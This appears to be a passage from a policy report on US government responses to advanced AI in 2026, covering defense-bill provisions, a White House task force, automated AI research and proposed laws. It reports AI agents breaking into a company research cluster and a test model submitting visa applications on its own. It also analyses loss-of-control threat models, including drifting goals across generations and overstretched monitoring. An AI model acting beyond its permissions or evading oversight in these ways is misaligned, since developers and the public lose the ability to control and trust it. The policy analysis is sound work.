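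The department's use of AI is already growing fast. In May, Stanley reported that its main AI platform had 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 AI agents. By September, he said, up to 2 million people a week were using it. A separate Pentagon team has until June 2027 to write a common method for assessing AI models, and until January 1, 2028, to assess the major systems in use. The steering committee closes one day before the second deadline, so its members will probably have to write their policy without most of the results.

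### What the 2027 defense act may add

The House passed its version of the 2027 act on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206. The bill would create a program to record, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The program could give future committees evidence about how often military AI fails. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported that the House committee's version also included a framework for putting new AI models into service faster.

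The Senate committee's bill calls for a department-wide system for using AI agents and would let the Pentagon create a military command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Basumallik and colleagues report that, for autonomous weapons, the House wants procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and stop the use of force, while the Senate would write much more detailed rules into law.

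With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists two proposals from March that deal directly with AGI. One would add progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. The other would make the chief digital and AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

Representative Pat Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, went much further in June. His proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative would run war games, write response plans and identify missing legal powers. It would have its own analysts to follow China's progress, and at least half of its technical staff would need graduate education in AI or equivalent experience. It would report to Congress every year, with no end date. These provisions would address several of the steering committee's weaknesses, including its lack of staff.

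Harrigan defines AGI by expert-level performance across a wide range of fields, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement. This definition is more useful to defense planners than a comparison with human intelligence in general, because it focuses on the abilities that matter most for security. It would still be hard to apply, since he does not specify how many of these fields a system must master.

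The amendment would also revive the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI by having the Pentagon study the value of a centralized, highly secure development project. The study would cover the project's staffing, its defenses against spies and its effect on relations with other countries. Congress could use the findings to weigh the objections to an AGI race before paying for one. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

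The full Senate had not passed its own bill by late July because Democrats had blocked debate, partly over the war with Iran. Negotiators have since started work on a final version, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defense spending. If the final act has no AGI provision, the steering committee will remain the only body the law requires the Pentagon to have for AGI preparation, and its authority will expire at the end of 2027.

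## The 2026 White House task force and AI that builds AI

If AI systems take over the research that produces new AI systems, the other trends federal bodies have forecast could all arrive sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, and people have since called it an "intelligence explosion", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose subjects include keeping AI models under control. It reports to the president and does not regulate companies.

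Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say that differing definitions cause much of the confusion about the subject. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, notes that some researchers use "self-improvement" even for a model that revises its own answer. The narrower idea that matters most for policy is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems.

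### How the loop would work

AI companies improve their models by writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and interpreting the results. AI agents can do parts of this work faster than people, and a company can run agents in much larger numbers than it could hire researchers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years, and that nearly all of it will be AI.

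Extra workers help only until something else holds up the research. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose programming takes 30 percent of a company's research time and AI does 80 percent of the programming instantly. The company saves 24 percent of its research time, so its research moves about 1.3 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half of the research work. Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

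Even fully automated research could slow down, because each advance tends to be harder to find than the last. Let r be the number of times AI's research ability doubles whenever cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but AI is working twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

| r | Length of each doubling | Time for five doublings if the first takes a year |
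|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 31 years |
| 1 | The same as the last | 5 years |
| 2 | 71 percent as long as the last | 2.8 years |

In this simple model, progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. Researchers have no reliable estimate of r, partly because past progress came from both new ideas and a rapidly growing supply of chips.

The model holds the number of chips fixed, but revenue from better AI could also pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback along with the technological kind. Growth in its model becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automated software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a "singularity", where modeled growth becomes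 infinite, within six years. Real growth would hit a limit before then, so the result is better evidence that a large acceleration is possible than of how far it would go.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI will become central to AI development, but expects repetition and waste to grow as companies add agents and chips, making progress closer to linear than exponential. Even modest waste would change the result in the table. If twice as many agents do only 1.4 times as much useful research, progress no longer accelerates even when r is 2. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, also expects shortages of data and computing power to slow progress.

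### Why it could lead to a loss of control

Automated research makes it harder for people to check what their AI systems are doing. If a company had 5,000 employees and 200,000 agents, employees who spent their entire eight-hour day supervising would have 12 minutes for each agent. The company would have to rely on other AI systems for most of the checking, and those systems could share the agents' flaws.

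A flaw can also pass from one generation to the next. A model that writes training code, produces training data and designs tests for its successor can influence that successor in many ways, by accident or otherwise. If each new generation has a 98 percent chance of keeping the goals its developers intended, the goals have a 67 percent chance of surviving 20 generations without any correction. Human checks between generations could correct most of the errors, but a company in a close race has a reason to shorten those checks.

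Faster AI development makes this worse. If examining a model properly takes three months, examiners can keep up with yearly releases, but they fall further behind with each release if a new model arrives every two months. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, thinks that without a slowdown the world will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that have the wrong goals and can hide them.

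Besides fast progress, that conclusion assumes that the systems acquire harmful goals and that safeguards fail to detect or contain them. Agents that speed up capability research could also improve those safeguards by speeding up research on monitoring and control. Whether they do depends on how companies divide the extra labor between the two. Safety research may also be harder to automate because its results are harder to score.

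The incidents of 2026 give the concern some support. OpenAI's agents broke into one of its research clusters, the kind of system a company uses to build its next models, although there is no sign that they tried to alter a successor.

### What companies and outsiders have measured

Most of the evidence on automated AI research comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own work.

| Measure | Latest figure | Who measured it |
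|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes | Over 80 percent, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26 percent, August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, compared with no AI help | Less than twice as fast, August 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Well-defined tasks of a few days, September 2026 | OpenAI |
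| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3), November 2026 | METR |

The 26 percent figure, up from under 1 percent in February, refers to work that Claude leads under human supervision. It does not mean that Claude has replaced a quarter of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's estimate is compatible with that judgment because more chips and staff, as well as better AI, can make models improve twice as fast as in earlier years.

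OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of a "research intern", which it defines as working under human direction while people set the priorities. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successes by OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's success rate for tasks of that length was 35 percent. If both figures describe the same tasks, agents completed fewer than 18 percent of them without help.

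Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. A paper by 22 researchers, published on September 28, reports tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). Both findings can be right, because the feedback could be weak in 2026 and strong two years later.

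Anthropic considers three scenarios, according to The Decoder: progress may stall, AI may make companies far more productive while people keep control of the direction, or AI may take over its own development completely. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and sees itself in the second scenario. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, akiranin quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who puts the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more.

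Outsiders have some reason to discount such forecasts. The business scholar Ethan Mollick sees both "some marketing" and sincere belief in Anthropic's account, and investors have put large sums into start-ups working on self-improving AI. But Anthropic also published the less impressive judgment that its research was not yet twice as fast. Even if the exact figures are unreliable, a rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is a warning for planners, because few federal rules take less than a year to write.

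### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is its chair. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs from the reported charter:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering
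- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

The task force's members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Treasury secretary, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The law also makes Michael a member of the Pentagon committee on artificial general intelligence, so he could connect the two groups' work.

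The task force will study AI's risks to finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological threats. Its report to the president must cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The charter also proposes considering whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

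The report is due on February 12, 2027, 120 days after the task force adopted its charter. That is enough time to collect existing evidence but not to run a large new study. The separate risk study by the president's science advisers will cover "model control and accountability", so loss of control is now officially part of the White House's work.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is responsible for a system through which laboratories would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The first case before the task force involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes.

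Such a reporting system could help officials spot a pattern that no single company can see. It will work poorly if companies decide for themselves what counts as an incident. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the Hugging Face attack until July 20, so a useful rule would cover unexplained behavior inside a company before anyone has proved that it caused harm. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

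Democrats have questioned whether the task force will lead to enforceable protections. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Her criticism fits the history of federal AI policy, since presidents have repeatedly replaced their predecessors' orders. But passing a statute takes longer than issuing an order, and a task force can draft legislation while Congress debates.

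### The voluntary accord

The task force is also in charge of a one-page accord that Trump signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised internal controls and internal teams to monitor AI's capabilities, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

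The accord has no legal force, though Trump calls it "morally binding". On December 3 the task force and the companies met to set dates for some of the promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies have agreed or aim to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
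| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls should monitor models' alignment and prevent the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as they did in the summer's break-ins. The dates let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not much about the quality of the audit. The standards are also due only 12 days before the task force's report, too late for the task force to judge how well they work.

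Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that AI companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is the main weakness, because a company could meet every deadline with standards that never require it to stop anything.

Clayton, who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. In finance, the law requires public companies to publish audited accounts, a federal board inspects the auditors, and bank examiners can demand records. The companies in the accord have agreed to outside audits, but the accord includes none of these powers.

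### What the government can check for itself

CAISI's pre-release testing is voluntary, and so is the process under Trump's June order on AI and security. Such tests are also a poor fit for automated AI research, because a company can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. To monitor this research, officials would need to know how companies use models inside their own laboratories, how much computing power those models control and how often people overrule them, which they can't learn by testing the finished product.

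Kupor wants the government to check companies' claims independently. In October, he described an arrangement in which outside auditors would report to corporate boards, while officials could verify compliance and enforce the rules, according to MeriTalk. He cited existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as part of the framework. Those laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and a court cannot easily reverse a loss of control over AI.

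Some agencies do have compulsory powers. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents in its investigations, and the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. The department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, which will coordinate cases and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force is meant to prevent misuse by foreign governments, criminals and companies, which does not clearly cover an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes.

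Federal experts can also assess some technical claims themselves. At the December meeting, officials repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The government has long employed many cryptographers, but it has far fewer people who have trained leading AI models, so it may depend more on companies when it assesses automated AI research.

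### Racing, pacing and China

The administration considers falling behind China a greater danger than moving too fast. Vance said in September that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Kupor argues that slowing down at home would not stop adversaries from advancing, because there is "no magical kill switch" for the technology.

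Several companies, by contrast, want to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination on pace across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

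A company can sincerely call for a slowdown while still racing its rivals. If it stops alone, it loses customers while its rivals continue, but if they all stop, each roughly keeps its current position and everyone gains time for safety work. The companies therefore want to coordinate, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products can violate antitrust law. As head of the Federal Trade Commission, Ferguson is well placed to say which kinds of cooperation would be legal.

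Kupor's objection is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but weaker against Anthropic's June proposal for a global mechanism that would let countries verify each other's slowdown. The main disagreement about that proposal is whether verification would work. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders may be able to detect. But automated research could consist of many smaller experiments in existing data centers, which would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary computing.

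The size of the American lead over China also matters. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the parameters of leading American models, though he offers no proof. If he is right, faster progress in American laboratories also speeds up China's, and better security would protect the lead more than faster development would.

The administration's chip policy complicates its argument. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If computing power limits automated research, sales on that scale could help China more than a short American pause would. Leaders of both parties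 in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

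An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network without orders. It doesn't limit what either country builds, but governments that want to negotiate limits later will need officials who already know each other and agree on basic terms.

### Bills to test, stop or ban advanced AI

Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of binding rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is the source for most of those in the table.

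| Bill | Main sponsor | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte | Incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments; Commerce may suspend a model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sen. Josh Hawley | Compulsory federal testing before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Sen. Mark Warner | A process led by NIST to test and verify models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu | Developers must be able to shut systems down; Homeland Security may order it |
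| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | No release of superintelligence; a pause in advanced development until a safety agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Rep. Ro Khanna | No models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. The program would test for signs of possible loss of control, among other dangers. The bill would end the voluntary system, but it restricts only the release of models, so a company could still use an untested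 model for its own research.

The FRONTIER Act would address that gap by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its release, if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would be hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Officials would need good information from inside the company and a low enough standard of proof to act on it.

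Trahan, who wrote the bill with Obernolte, is preparing a version that would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Trahan's version would have stronger rules on automated research, but without his support it would probably win fewer Republican votes.

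Disclosure has a practical advantage over a ban because it does not require a sharp legal line. A company can report how much of its research is done by AI and how fast that share is growing. To ban models "capable of" recursive self-improvement, the government would have to define where ordinary programming help ends, which is difficult when Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code.

The superintelligence bill has a similar problem. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models have done the first two. The ban would therefore cover many more systems if they had to meet only some of the criteria rather than all of them.

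Supporters of a ban can reply that reports alone do not stop a dangerous system from being built. If the danger comes from the first system that escapes control, a quarterly report would reach the government too late. This argument becomes stronger as AI speeds up the development of AI, but it also assumes that officials can define the dangerous systems without blocking many useful ones.

### What the November elections changed

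Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. As of December 1, they had at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

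Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, so his veto is the larger obstacle to a strong bill. Some Republicans favor new rules. Senator Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Voters' wishes are less specific than the results suggest. In an exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects, and many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Wiblin cites polls that deal more directly with safety, in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

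Congress may first have to decide which committee should write AI legislation. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI on September 29 (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026), and Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research in particular.

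The case for a new committee is that AI cuts across commerce, defense, labor and intelligence, which separate committees now handle. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions, and Cruz says that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense". A new panel would also need time to hire staff. Its value would depend on whether Congress let it send bills directly to the floor or only hold hearings and make recommendations.

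The idea's prospects are uncertain. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who supports a joint committee, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on December 1, and Schumer has not taken a position. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They want it to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond, but a caucus has no legal powers.

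Wiblin suggests several ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could pass measures with very broad support, such as whistleblower protection, or fund CAISI through a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as the military funding bill. Senators could also question nominees for AI-related jobs. These steps would not slow development much, but better-funded testers would give officials more warning.

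Congress can investigate without the president's signature. The new majorities gain subpoena power when Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Committees could demand the data that Anthropic removed from METR's November report, or question companies under oath about which models they are training and what evidence they have that automated research is safe. Companies would probably ask to answer in private to protect trade secrets. Even then, lawmakers could learn more about AI that builds AI than any federal agency can now require companies to disclose.
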